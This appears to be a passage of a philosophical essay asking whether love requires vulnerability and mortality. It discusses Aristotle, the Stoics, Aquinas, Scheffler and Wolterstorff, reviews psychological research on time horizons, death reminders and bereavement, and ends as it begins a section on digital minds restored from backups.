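In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre argues more broadly that nobody learns to think for themselves without help. Children have to learn from others to stand back from what they want at the moment and ask whether it is good, and adults still need friends to tell them when they are fooling themselves. We live in what he calls networks of giving and receiving. We usually cannot repay the people who gave us most or be repaid by those who most need us, so what we give and receive cannot be made to balance. He thinks this calls for "virtues of acknowledged dependence", which include generosity, gratitude and knowing how to accept help.

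MacIntyre criticizes the great-souled man, a character Aristotle admires, who likes to give benefits, is ashamed to receive them, and remembers those he gave better than those he received. MacIntyre thinks such a man is deceived about himself, because he depended on others as a baby and may depend on them again if he becomes old and confused.

This criticism works against human beings who pretend to be self-sufficient, but it would not apply to someone who really was. A 600-year-old woman who did not age would never become frail. She would still have been a baby once, but she could be grateful for the care she received then without needing anyone now. A being that had never been a child would have less dependence to acknowledge. But unless it was also infallible, it could still deceive itself and would need friends to point this out, even if it could not die or go hungry.

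### Being in need and being better off

These arguments often treat caring for someone as responding to a need. We can say a person needs something if she will be badly off without it, and benefits from it if she will be better off with it than without. A widower who talks to no one all week needs a visit. Ruby, who was sure to grow up safe and happy, did not need her mother Tess at her birthday. But the day was better with Tess there, and Tess's going was still an act of care.

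So acting out of care requires only that the other person can benefit, which is a much weaker condition than need. The attitude of caring may not require even this, since Tess seemed to go on caring when she had nothing left to do for Ruby.

Need adds obligation to a relationship. A brother fails his sister if he ignores her when she is seriously ill, but not if he doesn't learn a piano piece for her birthday. If people were never in need, they would owe each other less, and more of what they did for each other would be a gift. I think Nussbaum's phrase about "optional, playful" ties is right about this. It is unclear whether the change would be for the worse, because people value knowing that someone who is obliged to help will come, but they also value help from someone who had no obligation.

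### Friends who need nothing

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a happy and self-sufficient person would still have friends. The opposing argument is that such people already have what is good, so they need no one to supply what they lack. Aristotle replies that this confuses friends with useful people. Nobody would choose to have every good thing on condition of being alone, and happy people want others for whom they can do good. They also take pleasure in their friends' good actions, which they can see more clearly than their own. Unlike cattle, which only graze in the same field, human beings live together by sharing conversation and thought.

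None of these reasons involves danger, poverty or death. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, a companion work, Aristotle goes further and suggests that when people lack nothing, they look for others to enjoy things with, and choose them better than they do when in need. This is convincing, because a man who can't pay his rent may find it hard to tell whether he likes his generous friend or only the generosity, and his friend may not know either. Aristotle thinks that friendships based on usefulness end when the usefulness does, while those based on character tend to last.

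One could object that Aristotle's happy people do need something, since Aristotle himself says they need friends. Werner adds a reason from Aristotle, that a friend is "another self" who reflects us back to ourselves and pushes us to improve. But in that case they need friendship itself, because a good life includes it, and not as a solution to some separate problem such as hunger or fear. Nussbaum's argument requires separate problems of that kind, because they give courage and parental protection their point. If wanting a friend's company counts as being in need, then immortals can be in need too, and her contrast between them and us disappears.

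Aristotle's friends are an imperfect counterexample. They are humans who eat, age and can lose everything in a war, and he says their self-sufficiency already includes having a family and fellow citizens. They may also have become capable of friendship by growing up among people they needed. The example does establish that people still have reasons for having friends when their usual needs are met, and Aristotle thinks the best friendships are found among people in this position.

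Aristotle denies that a god would have friends, and he also doubts that we should wish for our friends to become gods, because they would then be too far above us to remain friends. This worry about inequality gives Odysseus a reason to be wary of Calypso, but it would not keep two gods from being friends. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle denies friends to a god because human wellbeing depends on something beyond ourselves, while a god is his own wellbeing. Such a god has no needs, but he lacks friends because he takes no interest in anything except himself. A being with no needs who enjoyed someone else's company, and was glad when things went well for that person, would have every reason for friendship that Aristotle gives.

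## Whether love requires being open to hurt

A being that needed nothing, but was glad when a friend's life went well, would presumably be sorry when it went badly. It could therefore be hurt even if nobody died. Several philosophers think that love involves this kind of exposure. They begin with what the lover lets herself feel or lose, rather than with the danger to the person loved, as Hägglund did.

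### Lowering one's defences

Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, models love on Kant's account of respect. Kant described respect as awareness of a value that checks our self-love. I may want to use you for my own purposes, but recognising you as a person stops me. Velleman thinks love is also an awareness of someone's value, but one that checks our tendency to protect ourselves emotionally from other people. "Love disarms our emotional defenses; it makes us vulnerable to the other," he writes.

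Many of these defences keep people from noticing what would upset them. A man who finds his brother's loneliness upsetting, for example, may avoid noticing it. If he lowers his defences, he sees his brother properly and responds to what he sees, often with sympathy. Velleman thinks this is why love tends to make people generous, though he denies that it includes a standing desire to benefit anyone. A teacher who loves a student may show it by keeping her distance. Lowering the defences also allows people to feel hurt, anger, resentment and even hatred.

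Velleman's account of love need not exclude a being that nothing can hurt. It has two parts, awareness of a person's value and the lowering of defences, and a being that never had defences could have the first without the second. Kant similarly held that a perfectly holy being would not feel respect for the moral law, because it would have no self-love for the law to restrain, and he did not think this made the being any worse.

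A toddler lacks defences because she has not learned to hide from other people's feelings, and she is easily hurt. An invulnerable being would lack them because nothing could affect it anyway. Velleman has good reason to doubt that such a being loves, since he thinks love lets another person affect us. But people can affect us by delighting us as well as by hurting us. Letting others affect us brings the possibility of pain in creatures like us, and Velleman gives no argument that it must do so in every creature.

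### Gaining and losing with someone else

*The Reasons of Love by Harry G. Frankfurt* (2020), a review of Frankfurt's 2004 book, sets out four features that he thought all love must have. Lovers care about the beloved's wellbeing for its own sake, love that particular person, identify with her, and cannot start or stop loving just by deciding to. A lover identifies with the beloved, in Frankfurt's sense, by taking her interests as his own, so that he gains when those interests prosper and loses when they suffer.

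Frankfurt's view concerns how well the lover's life is going, which can differ from how he feels. Suppose Omar's sister breaks her back in a climbing accident on Wednesday, but he feels no different until he hears about it on Friday. On Frankfurt's view, he is already worse off on Wednesday because something he cares about has gone badly. So a lover who never felt any pain could still be made worse off by loving.

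Whiting (2025), in *Love and Identification with the Beloved*, denies that love requires identification. She criticises Frankfurt's use of Agamemnon, who in Greek myth killed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Frankfurt treats this as a kind of self-sacrifice because Agamemnon identified with Iphigenia. That is an odd description, since she died and he survived. Whiting prefers Aristotle and Iris Murdoch, who thought of love as concern for someone distinct from oneself and valuable in her own right. If Whiting is right, a father who loves his daughter will normally suffer when she does, but his suffering results from his love and need not be part of what love is.

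Robert Nozick says in "Love's Bond" (1989) that when something bad happens to a friend, you feel sad for her, but when it happens to someone you love, something bad also happens to you. In *The Metaphysics of Love*, Heaton and Roige Mas (2014) summarise his view of romantic love as a bonding of wellbeing, decisions and mood, in which two people form a "we" while each keeps an individual identity.

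A simple model shows how much a mutual tie can matter. Suppose a husband loses a job, which would cost him 12 points of wellbeing if he lived alone, and that each lover's wellbeing falls by half of whatever the other loses. If she loves him and he does not love her, she loses 6 points and he loses 12. If they love each other, her unhappiness makes his worse, which makes hers worse, and so on. His loss x and her loss y then satisfy x = 12 + y/2 and y = x/2, so he loses 16 and she loses 8. The loop magnifies good news to the same degree. (Real couples also comfort each other, which the model leaves out.)

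The philosopher Alan Soble objects that a couple whose interests merged completely would be like the lovers Hephaestus offered to weld together, with nobody left for either to care about. But Nozick's lovers keep their separate identities, and the example's tie of one half leaves her plenty of room to put his interests ahead of her own. The example does not require either of them to be mortal.

### The cost of attachment

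Unlike Scheffler's earlier argument from scarce time, his argument about attachment in *One Life to Lead* (2025) does not make death essential. Everyone has reason to treat any person decently, but valuing someone, in Scheffler's sense, also takes emotional investment. Nobody can be invested in everyone, so valuing is selective, and people do things for a friend that they would not do for a stranger of equal worth. Scheffler concludes, in a sentence quoted in Thomas Nagel's London Review of Books review, that "only a person who valued nothing could achieve emotional invulnerability."

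Scheffler adds that people respond emotionally to what happens to a relationship as well as to what happens to the other person. Two immortal friends could both be healthy, busy and successful but no longer on speaking terms, and this could upset each of them a great deal. He also thinks that people want to respond to needs they did not create. A good friend gives weight to what his friend thinks is good for her, even when he disagrees. This gives her some control over how his own life goes, and she would still have it if he were immortal.

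Shpall (2018), in *A Tripartite Theory of Love*, defines love as devotion that "renders vulnerable and expresses liking". By vulnerability he means an emotional sensitivity rooted in the devotion. One of his examples is Nancy, whose baby daughter has a disease that will kill her within a few years. Another is Teresa, a nun who devotes her life to God. Teresa does not think God can die or come to harm, but most of her strongest feelings concern him. Shpall counts both as cases of love, so his definition does not require the beloved to be in danger.

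Scheffler's remark about invulnerability is probably true of nearly everyone, but a person could in principle value only things they could not lose through bad luck, which is roughly what the Stoics recommended.

### Kissing a mortal child

The Stoics thought that the only real goods lie in a person's own character and judgment, which nobody else can damage. Epictetus, a Stoic teacher born in the first century, told his students to remind themselves when they kissed a child or wife that they were kissing a mortal, so that a death would not disturb them. Robertson (2021), in *The Stoic Kiss of Death*, discusses the longer version in the *Discourses*. There Epictetus advises enjoying a child's company as one enjoys a drinking glass, knowing it may break, and silently telling the child during the kiss, "Tomorrow you will die." Epictetus also compares longing for a son who is gone to wanting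 figs in winter.

Epictetus meant this as advice on how to love. His word for love here, *philostorgia*, means parents' natural affection, and he argues that if such affection is good, it cannot harm us. In *Discourses Book 1 Chapter 11*, he questions a father who was so upset by his daughter's illness that he left the house until it was over, saying he did so out of love. Epictetus asks whether the girl's nurse, who was also fond of her, should have left too, and whether the man would want his own family to show their affection this way when he was ill. Sadler's *Explaining Epictetus on Love and Friendships* points out that Epictetus considers family affection natural and good, and so holds that it cannot conflict with reason. On this view, the father's leaving was unreasonable and so not affectionate.

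The Stoics thus think that people whose love leaves them open to hurt have lost their freedom and, often, their usefulness. Epictetus says that even Odysseus was not a good man if he really sat weeping for his wife on Calypso's shore. But Penelope might reasonably have preferred a husband who wept for her, and critics think the Stoic has lost the other person, because nothing that happens to her can affect him.

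The size of the disagreement depends on how one reads the Stoics. In *Attachment and Detachment in Daoism, Buddhism, and Stoicism*, Wong (2006) contrasts Nussbaum's reading, that they want us to root out special feeling for particular people, with Lawrence Becker's, that they want us to be resilient. In *Stoic Detachment; is this a myth?*, Gill (2017) argues that the word "detachment" is misleading, because the Stoics encouraged deep involvement in family life and friendship, and the charge against them rests largely on the passage about kissing. Robertson doubts that Epictetus expected a bereaved parent to feel nothing. If these defenders are right, a Stoic father's grief will hurt him without ruining him, and he is as vulnerable as Scheffler says anyone with attachments must be. Only a stricter Stoicism offers a real alternative to Scheffler's view. Some passages do support that stricter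 reading, such as Epictetus's statement that we should not be unhappy on anyone's account.

Epictetus's story of the runaway father shows that distress can stop people from caring for each other, but not that they would care better without any distress. *Does God ever feel distressed?*, in Christianity Today, describes how its writer fell seriously ill as a boy, a week after his father's burial. His mother carried him on her back to a hospital about 10 miles away, crying as she walked and telling him that they would make it. She was probably at least as distressed as the runaway father, but she stayed with her sick child and looked after him, as the father should have done.

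### A God who loves without suffering

The same writer concludes that a love that does not suffer with the beloved "is not love at all", and he includes God's love in this. For most of Christian history, theologians held instead that God loves everyone and is impassible, meaning that nothing can act on him or make him suffer. This is the hardest test for the idea that love requires being open to hurt, because such a God could not be hurt in any of the ways discussed so far.

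Anselm of Canterbury, in *How he is compassionate and passionless*, a chapter of his *Proslogion* (1078), asks how God can be compassionate if he feels no sympathy. He answers that we experience the effects of compassion, because God rescues us from our misery, but God does not experience the feeling. Thomas Aquinas takes a similar view in *Whether mercy can be attributed to God?*, arguing that sorrowing over other people's misery does not belong to God, but dispelling it very much does.

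Aquinas gives the reasoning behind this in *Whether love exists in God?* He treats love as an act of the will, because to love someone is to will good to them. Human emotions also involve changes in the body, and God has no body. Even apart from the body, some emotions imply an imperfection in whoever has them, since we desire a good we lack and feel sorrow over an evil we suffer. Love and joy imply no imperfection, so Aquinas concludes that God literally loves and rejoices, but is sorrowful or angry only figuratively. In *Of God and His Creatures*, he also rules out fear, because no evil could happen to God.

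The weak point is the claim about sorrow. It fits a toothache, which is an evil for the person who has it, but compassion is sorrow about an evil that someone else suffers. Nora's grief over Hanna's breakdown is not a sign of a defect in Nora, and most of us would think less of her if she felt nothing. Aquinas could reply that her grief is still painful, so two people now suffer instead of one. That added suffering is bad, and it is justified only if it benefits Hanna or the friendship.

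Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, came to reject the traditional view. In *On grief, and not theologizing about it*, he describes learning by telephone in June 1983 that his son Eric had died while climbing. He wrote about the loss in *Lament for a Son* (1987). Patheos' *Love and pain* quotes his remark that "Love in our world is suffering love." He applied this to God too, and *Impassibility and the God Who Loves* (2015) quotes him as saying that God is love and "That is why he suffers", because to love a suffering world is to suffer.

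Wolterstorff's claim is only about love for people who are in pain. According to a review from Baylor University (2023), he calls mourners "aching visionaries" who have caught sight of a promised day without death or tears. He presumably expects people to love each other on that day. If so, he cannot think that love always involves suffering, only that it does when the beloved suffers.

Jürgen Moltmann, a German theologian, claimed in *The Crucified God* (1972) that a God who could not suffer could not love. He thought that when Jesus was crucified, the Son suffered dying and the Father suffered the death of his Son. Thomas Weinandy, who defends the traditional view that God cannot suffer, asks in his First Things article *Does God Suffer?* why Christians missed this for almost two thousand years if it is so obvious. Those who agree with Moltmann usually blame the influence of Greek philosophy.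 At least one early Christian did notice it. *Does the Father Suffer?* (2003) quotes a homily by Origen, a third-century theologian, which says that the Father himself is not impassible and takes pity on those who pray to him.

Believers in distress want different things from God. In *Undying Love*, Billings, a theologian writing about his own grave illness, reports that the idea of a suffering God troubled him and that he took comfort in a love that suffering could not affect. The boy on his mother's back was comforted by someone who suffered with him. The two reports are compatible, because a trapped miner may be glad of the man beside him and still want rescuers who are not trapped. But they suggest that people want two different things from love.

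### Willing someone's good and being moved by her pain

Suppose Nora goes to stay with Hanna after the breakdown. She cooks, finds a doctor and sits up with her at night because she wants Hanna to be well for Hanna's own sake, but she feels nothing when Hanna cries. This Nora loves Hanna by Aquinas's definition, and she does not have to be capable of suffering to do so. Epictetus describes something similar when he says he will try, within limits, to relieve another person's sorrow but will not make it his own.

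Nora is still exposed in one way, because she wants Hanna to recover and Hanna may never do so. Aquinas's God avoids even this, since Aquinas holds that whatever God wills without qualification happens. Anyone less than all-powerful who wills another person's good may find that it does not come about, whether or not this hurts them.

One might doubt that the unfeeling Nora cares about Hanna at all. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* holds that caring about something means being emotionally affected by what happens to it, such as by being afraid when it is in danger and relieved when the danger passes. By this standard, dogs and cats care about things, whereas missiles and computers only have goals. (This applies to ordinary computers, not to a digital mind that had feelings.) The standard is too strict if it requires people to feel something whenever they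 care. A woman who has nursed her dying husband for months may be too tired to feel anything, though she still loves him. But we expect that she felt something earlier and would again if she could rest.

Aquinas's God also differs from a missile in that he rejoices. So we should imagine a third Nora, who is delighted by each of Hanna's good days and perfectly calm on the bad ones. She would make an excellent nurse but a strange friend, because Hanna could tell her about the worst night of her life and she would be exactly as cheerful as before. In *Personal Love and Intimacy*, the philosopher Bennett Helm doubts that accounts of love as concern for someone's good can explain love's intimacy. The third Nora supports his doubt, because Hanna is still alone with her grief even though Nora's concern for her is complete.

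Willing someone's good therefore does not require vulnerability, but being moved by her pain does, because nobody can share a grief without being able to grieve. So I think Anselm and Aquinas have the stronger case that love without suffering is possible, and Wolterstorff has the stronger case that it would lack something. It would lack a relational good, the company of someone who is pained by one's pain. This could matter less between God and a human being than between two friends, if God understands the pain completely without feeling it. A friend who was never moved would probably also misunderstand a good deal, since people often learn how bad something is by minding it.

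A lover can be capable of grief without ever having to grieve, like Tess, whose daughter Ruby was sure to be safe and happy. Love in Wolterstorff's world without tears could be like this, because people would still be capable of being hurt but nothing would hurt them.

### Hurt without being destroyed

A being that cannot die could still be open to hurt. Moltmann's God the Father cannot die, but he loses a son. Demeter, also immortal, stopped eating when she lost her daughter. If Idris told Nora that he no longer loved her, she would be hurt, and knowing that she would survive might not comfort her much.

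Most of the injuries people suffer in love cannot kill them, but they can still be serious. A mother whose grown son stops returning her calls is in no danger, yet it may be the worst thing that has ever happened to her.

Grief is no milder while it lasts just because it takes up a small share of a life. This answers another doubt, that any grief would be trivial for someone with endless time. Two years of grief take up 2.5% of an 80-year life and 0.2% of a 1,000-year life, and the share shrinks towards zero in a life that never ends. But a four-year-old who has lost her favourite toy is still upset at bedtime, even though she will have forgotten it in a month.

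The most difficult case is a being that can switch off its pain, as a digital mind might if it could edit its own feelings. Frankfurt would say that if it could delete its love as easily, it had never loved, since he thinks love is not under our direct control. If it could delete only the pain, Velleman's account suggests a different answer. The switch would be another emotional defence, as leaving was for the father in Epictetus who left his sick daughter, and loving someone would partly mean not using it. Humans have emotional defences too, and we still consider them vulnerable, but it matters when they use those defences. A widow who switched off her grief 30 years after her husband's death could still have loved him deeply, but that would be harder to believe if she had done it on the way home from the hospital.

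## What studies of short time, death reminders and bereavement show

Werner suggests that immortals would take their relationships less seriously. Psychologists can't test this prediction directly, but they have gathered evidence that bears on it by studying people who think their time is short, people whom an experimenter has just reminded of death, and people who have lost a husband or wife.

### Choosing whom to spend half an hour with

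The Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen holds that people's social goals depend on how much time they think they have left. People who expect a long future seek new knowledge and acquaintances that may be useful later, while those who expect a short one prefer the people they already love. She calls this socioemotional selectivity theory, and first used it to explain why older people report better emotional wellbeing than the young despite the hardships of ageing. The theory resembles Scheffler's claim that scarce time makes people set priorities.

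Researchers usually test the theory by asking people whether they would rather spend a free half hour with a close relative, a new acquaintance with whom they seem to have much in common, or the author of a book they have read. Jiang and Carstensen (2023) report in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* that young adults typically spread their choices fairly evenly, while older people favour the relative.

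Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, tested whether age or time left explains why older people prefer familiar company more than younger people do. When people in the United States and Hong Kong imagined having 20 extra years of life, older people no longer preferred those they knew well. When people imagined an imminent move, both young and old preferred familiar company. Hong Kong's return to China in 1997 provided a test outside the laboratory. A year before the handover, only older residents preferred familiar company. Two months before it, both age groups did, and a year after it, only the older group did.

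Asking older people to imagine living 20 more years is the closest this research comes to an experiment on life extension. Those who imagined the extra time no longer put their families first. Younger people answer the same way and can still love their families, so the result supports Scheffler less than it seems to. A student who would rather spend a spare half hour with a novelist than with her mother may simply expect to see her mother at the weekend. Her choice reflects how she divides her time and is a poor guide to how deeply she loves anyone.

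The move and the handover both made young people choose as older people do, though neither involved dying. A woman who emigrates loses time with her family but may live another 60 years, and Hong Kong's residents did not expect their lives to end in July 1997. An immortal about to emigrate would have the same reason to spend her last week at home with her sister. This fits Kolodny's reply to Scheffler, that a limited lifespan is only one source of scarcity.

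People may also need some self-control to act on a sense that time is short. Segerstrom, Geiger and colleagues, in *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults*, ran one experiment with 101 young adults and another with 42 younger and 39 older ones. The effect of limited time on their social preferences depended on how depleted their self-control was. This makes more sense if people are planning how to use their time, which takes effort, than if a sense of limited time simply makes them love their families more.

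Imagining a long life is also very different from having one. In *About time?*, Kennedy and Mather (2026) asked young adults to write about their plans as if they would live to 120, or as if they had six healthy months left. They measured how much pleasant and unpleasant pictures distracted the participants from a rapid visual task. In three experiments, with 236, 431 and 259 participants, the writing made little difference to how distracted they were. These experiments tested attention, so the result does not contradict the findings about relatives and novelists. But in the first experiment, students spent an average of just under three minutes imagining that they would live to 120. Someone who really had a century ahead would have decades to get used to the idea, and their friends might have another century too.

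### The pandemic and serious illness

COVID-19 made death seem closer to people of all ages. Jiang and Carstensen asked two groups of Americans the half-hour question in spring 2020, and two more in 2021, after vaccines had arrived. The table shows the percentage who chose the relative.

| Survey | Participants | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
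| May 2020 | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

In 2020 the differences between age groups were not statistically significant, and Jiang and Carstensen conclude that young people's preferences were indistinguishable from older people's at the height of the pandemic. By June 2021, the odds that a young adult would choose the relative were less than half those for someone over 60 (odds ratio 0.435).

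This is a little too strong, because young adults were the least likely to choose the relative in all four surveys, and samples of this size can easily miss a real gap of 7 to 11 points. When the surveys are combined, the share of young adults who chose the relative fell from about 65% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, while the share in the oldest group barely changed, from 74% to 72%. The age gap therefore grew by about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 21. The change among young adults looks real, but the evidence that they changed more than older people did is weaker.

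It is also unclear whether a sense of having little time caused the change. Lockdowns separated families, and the relative participants could choose was one they had not seen recently. Jiang and Carstensen did not measure how much time people thought they had left. When they asked one group to explain their choices, most said that family made them feel calm and protected. People say such things when they are frightened or lonely, and an immortal could feel frightened or lonely too.

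*Socio-Emotional Selectivity in Patients With Severe Chronic or Life-Threatening Conditions* (Ingwald, Mussehl and Gaschler, 2026) reviews 13 studies, mostly of people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and concludes that patients give priority to close emotional ties. In one study, people with Alzheimer's disease sorted cards showing social activities and preferred the emotionally meaningful ones, with a medium to large effect (d = 0.62, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations). In another, newly diagnosed cancer patients chose familiar company more often than healthy people did. Over the next six months, the patients who thought their treatment was working became more interested in meeting new people.

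The cancer patients' recovery of interest fits Carstensen's theory well. But a patient who feels better has more energy as well as more hope, and no longer needs her sister to drive her to the hospital. Cancer causes pain and dependence as well as shortening a person's expected life, so these studies cannot separate the effect of mortality from the effect of need. Six of the 13 studies examined whether patients with more support felt better, not whether a short future draws people closer.

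### Little time and treasured time

Carstensen's theory also implies that a sense of limited time should be good for people's emotional lives, but the evidence has gone against this. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge several studies in which people who saw their future as more limited felt no better, and in some cases worse. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Future time perspective and well-being*, examine whether the conflict arises partly because researchers draw conclusions about individuals from differences between groups. It could, because even if older people are happier on average and have less time left, a particular woman of 70 may not become happier as her time runs out.

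Carstensen's group has responded by changing what it measures. In *Time Horizons Versus Time Savoring*, Matteson, Chu and Carstensen (2022) gave 1,384 adults a new questionnaire about how much they value time as it grows short. Scores rose modestly with age (r = 0.23, or about 5% of the variation), and people with higher scores were happier and less depressed. *What's time got to do with it?* (2024) argues that the older questionnaires missed this growing appreciation of time and describes a scale designed to capture it. In *Appreciation of Time and Emotional Well-Being in Adulthood*, Growney, Matteson and Carstensen (2025) used that scale with 406 adults and found that those who appreciated their remaining time more also had a stronger preference for emotionally meaningful company.

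These are correlations, and happy people may simply find it easier to appreciate their time. If the revised theory is right, though, it helps Scheffler's critics somewhat. Treasuring their time would draw people towards those they love, and having little time left would be one reason to treasure it. Nora and Idris, who could never die, might treasure the years of Leo's childhood because those years would not come back. We don't know whether they would treasure an ordinary Tuesday evening, since nobody has studied people who can't die.

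### Reminders of death

Terror management theory makes death more central than Carstensen does. It starts from the fact that people want to live and know they will die, which could fill them with terror. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that, under the theory, people control this terror by holding on to a shared worldview, self-esteem and close relationships. Relationships were added later. The early research dealt with worldviews and self-esteem, according to *Infodemic*, a study of how thoughts of death affect the sharing of news.

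The psychologists Mario Mikulincer, Victor Florian and Gilad Hirschberger did much of the research on how reminders of death affect relationships. In experiments they published in 2002, people who had just answered questions about their own death reported more commitment to their romantic partners than people asked about something else. Thinking about problems in a relationship also seemed to make thoughts of death come to mind more easily. In related work, reminders of death made people more willing to compromise on what they wanted in a partner.

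If these results are sound, fear of death gives people one motive for staying close to each other. But a man who clings to his wife because she eases his fear is using her, as Werner says of lovers who want immortality from each other. Someone who lowers his standards after thinking about death seems to care more about having a partner than about who that partner is. The husband may still love his wife for her own sake, but the experiments do not show that fear of death is the reason.

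The death-reminder experiments also cannot show that love needs mortality. All the participants knew they were mortal, including the control group, who were thinking about something else at the time. The control group also reported being committed to their partners, only slightly less than the people reminded of death. A defender of Scheffler could say that a background awareness of death supports everyone's love, whether or not they are thinking about it. That may be true, but bringing death to mind for a few minutes does not test it.

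A large replication also gives reason to doubt the basic effect. In 1994 Jeff Greenberg and colleagues reported that Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred someone who praised the United States to someone who criticised it. An influential 2010 meta-analysis estimated that such reminders had an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations across many kinds of outcome. Klein, Cook and colleagues then repeated the 1994 experiment with over 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories, some of which had advice from the original researchers. *Many Labs 4* reports their result, an effect of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

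If we picked one person at random from the group that wrote about death and one from the control group, the first would show the stronger reaction about 71% of the time with an effect of 0.8. With an effect of 0.07, this would happen about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Armand Chatard, Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, replied that the project had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the effect in the remaining ones that had used the original researchers' advice. Their complaint was reasonable, but the result depends heavily on which laboratories are included. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis that varied the choice of studies and the statistical assumptions, and most versions gave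 evidence against the effect.

Other attempts to replicate the effect have also failed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports one experiment with 101 people in Norway and another with 784 in the United States. *Not so terrifying after all?* reports more failures. But a psychologist who has argued against terror management theory for three decades says his laboratory has reproduced the effect more than a dozen times.

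Reminders of death do make people think about it. *Registered Replication Report* confirmed this with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories, and found that the thoughts were easier to detect straight away than after a delay. It is doubtful whether these thoughts then lead people to defend their country or draw closer to their partner.

Klein and colleagues did not ask about partners, so their study does not refute the experiments on commitment. But those experiments used the same kind of reminder, and the best-known result in that literature shrank almost to nothing in a large test. I would not put much weight on the commitment experiments until someone has repeated them on a similar scale.

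### How widowed people fare

Bereavement research concerns real deaths, not imagined ones. The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues used a study that had interviewed married people before either spouse died, so they could compare the survivors with how they had been beforehand. *The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health* reports the four patterns they found:

- 66.3% were resilient, with stable and fairly good functioning throughout.
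- 14.5% had chronic depression.
- 10.1% had been depressed before the death and improved after it.
- 9.1% had chronic grief.

Most of the resilient people did grieve. They felt emotional pain and yearning and had intrusive thoughts of the dead person, but these eased over weeks and months. *From my life, she will never be gone* (Beeris, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2025), a case study, takes its title from a widowed person who had adapted to the loss in this way. It describes only one person, but it shows that someone can be resilient and still feel attached to the dead.

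How many people count as resilient depends on the method. In an analysis of data from the same study, published in 2002, Bonanno's group had put the figure at about 46%. The psychologists Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar later showed that such estimates rest partly on statistical assumptions, such as that everyone within a group follows much the same course. When they relaxed these assumptions, far fewer people looked resilient.

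Estimates of resilience also depend on which outcomes a study uses. Infurna and Luthar followed 421 widowed Australians and found that about 66% were resilient in life satisfaction, but only 8% were resilient on all five of their measures, which included mood and physical health. Agahi, Augustsson and colleagues (2024), in *Psychosocial resilience surrounding age-typical losses among older adults in Sweden*, used life satisfaction alone. Bennett, Morselli and colleagues (2019), in *Trajectories of resilience among widows*, combined it with loneliness, hopelessness and depressive symptoms in a study of 309 older people. A widowed person can be satisfied with life overall and still be lonely, so these studies could reach different figures without contradicting each other.

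### Whether recovery shows how little we matter

Drawing on Bonanno's work, the philosopher Dan Moller argued in 2007 that if a surviving husband or wife is functioning normally again within a few months, we seem to matter less to our spouses than we thought. Most people think they matter enormously. An employee who believes she is indispensable would learn a similar lesson if the firm did just as well after she left.

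The reanalyses weaken Moller's premise, because a survivor who is resilient on one measure may be struggling on several others. But even on the lower estimates, some people recover quickly, and Moller could still say that those people did not need their partners very much.

That may be right about need, but it does not follow that their partners mattered little to them. A Danish study of national registers, *Sex differences in health care expenditures and mortality after spousal bereavement*, found that widowed men's risk of dying rose sharply soon after the death and mostly stayed above that of comparable men, while widowed women, except the youngest, were no more likely to die than other women. Many of the men had probably relied on their wives for meals, medical appointments and friends. That seems a likelier explanation than that most of these husbands mattered far less to their wives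 than their wives did to them. The harm to a survivor is therefore a poor measure of how much the dead person mattered.

A better test of how much someone matters would be to ask a widower who sleeps well and enjoys his work what he would give to have his wife back. He might give up his house and his career, and a depression questionnaire would not measure that. If love is caring about someone for her own sake, his answer is better evidence of it than his appetite or his sleep. Bonanno's figures do count against the separate belief that our partners could not cope without us, but a woman who loves her husband should hope that he could.

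These replies do not answer Moller's second worry, that someone who has stopped grieving for his wife may no longer take in how much he has lost. Her death is as bad as it was on the day she died, but he no longer feels how bad it is. On this view, recovery looks like a failure to see something true, even if it does not prove that his love was shallow.

### Why grief can fade

Scheffler takes up this puzzle in *One Life to Lead*. As Thomas Nagel describes it in his London Review of Books review, the reason for grief is that someone has died, and she remains dead, so it can seem disloyal to stop grieving.

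Scheffler answers that grief, besides being painful, interrupts the mourner's usual making of plans and acting on them, because his attention goes to the person he has lost and so to the past. He still has reasons to lead his life: his daughter needs help with her homework and his students need teaching. Over time he becomes able to respond to these reasons again. In Scheffler's view, they "gradually prevail" even though he has not discovered a reason to stop grieving.

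This is a good reply to the charge of disloyalty. A widower who returns to his work need not think that his wife's death has become less bad, any more than a doctor who turns to her next patient thinks that the last one has stopped mattering. The reply also answers much of Moller's second worry, because a man can know exactly what he has lost without thinking about it all day. He would be failing to see his loss only if he could no longer recognize it when he thought about her.

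The account explains why grief may end but explains less about when. If a man feels only a brief pang at his wife's funeral and is planning a holiday that evening, his reasons to lead his life have prevailed, but most people would still doubt that he loved her. Scheffler can say that the death of someone we love ought to halt our lives for a while, and Nagel reports that he considers this an appropriate reaction. But the competition between reasons doesn't determine how long this should last. That seems to depend on what the two people were to each other, and perhaps on what else is in the survivor's life.

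This explanation does not require the mourner's own life to be short, although Scheffler's argument from scarcity emphasizes limited time. An ageless widow with an average of 1,000 years ahead of her would have more future to return to than any widow has now. On Scheffler's account, she could recover in a few years without betraying her husband. If loyalty instead required her to grieve for as long as he was dead, a single loss could take up the rest of her life. Scheffler adds that emotions differ in how they should change over time, and that there is no comparable reason for gratitude to fade. She could still be grateful to her husband 900 years later.

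## Digital minds that can be restored from a backup

A widow's husband stays dead however well she recovers, but someone whose partner was a digital mind might get that partner back. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel describes Shriya, who is restored from a backup after a fatal parachuting accident but loses five months of memories. She has a companion, Alaleh, and we can suppose that the two are a couple.

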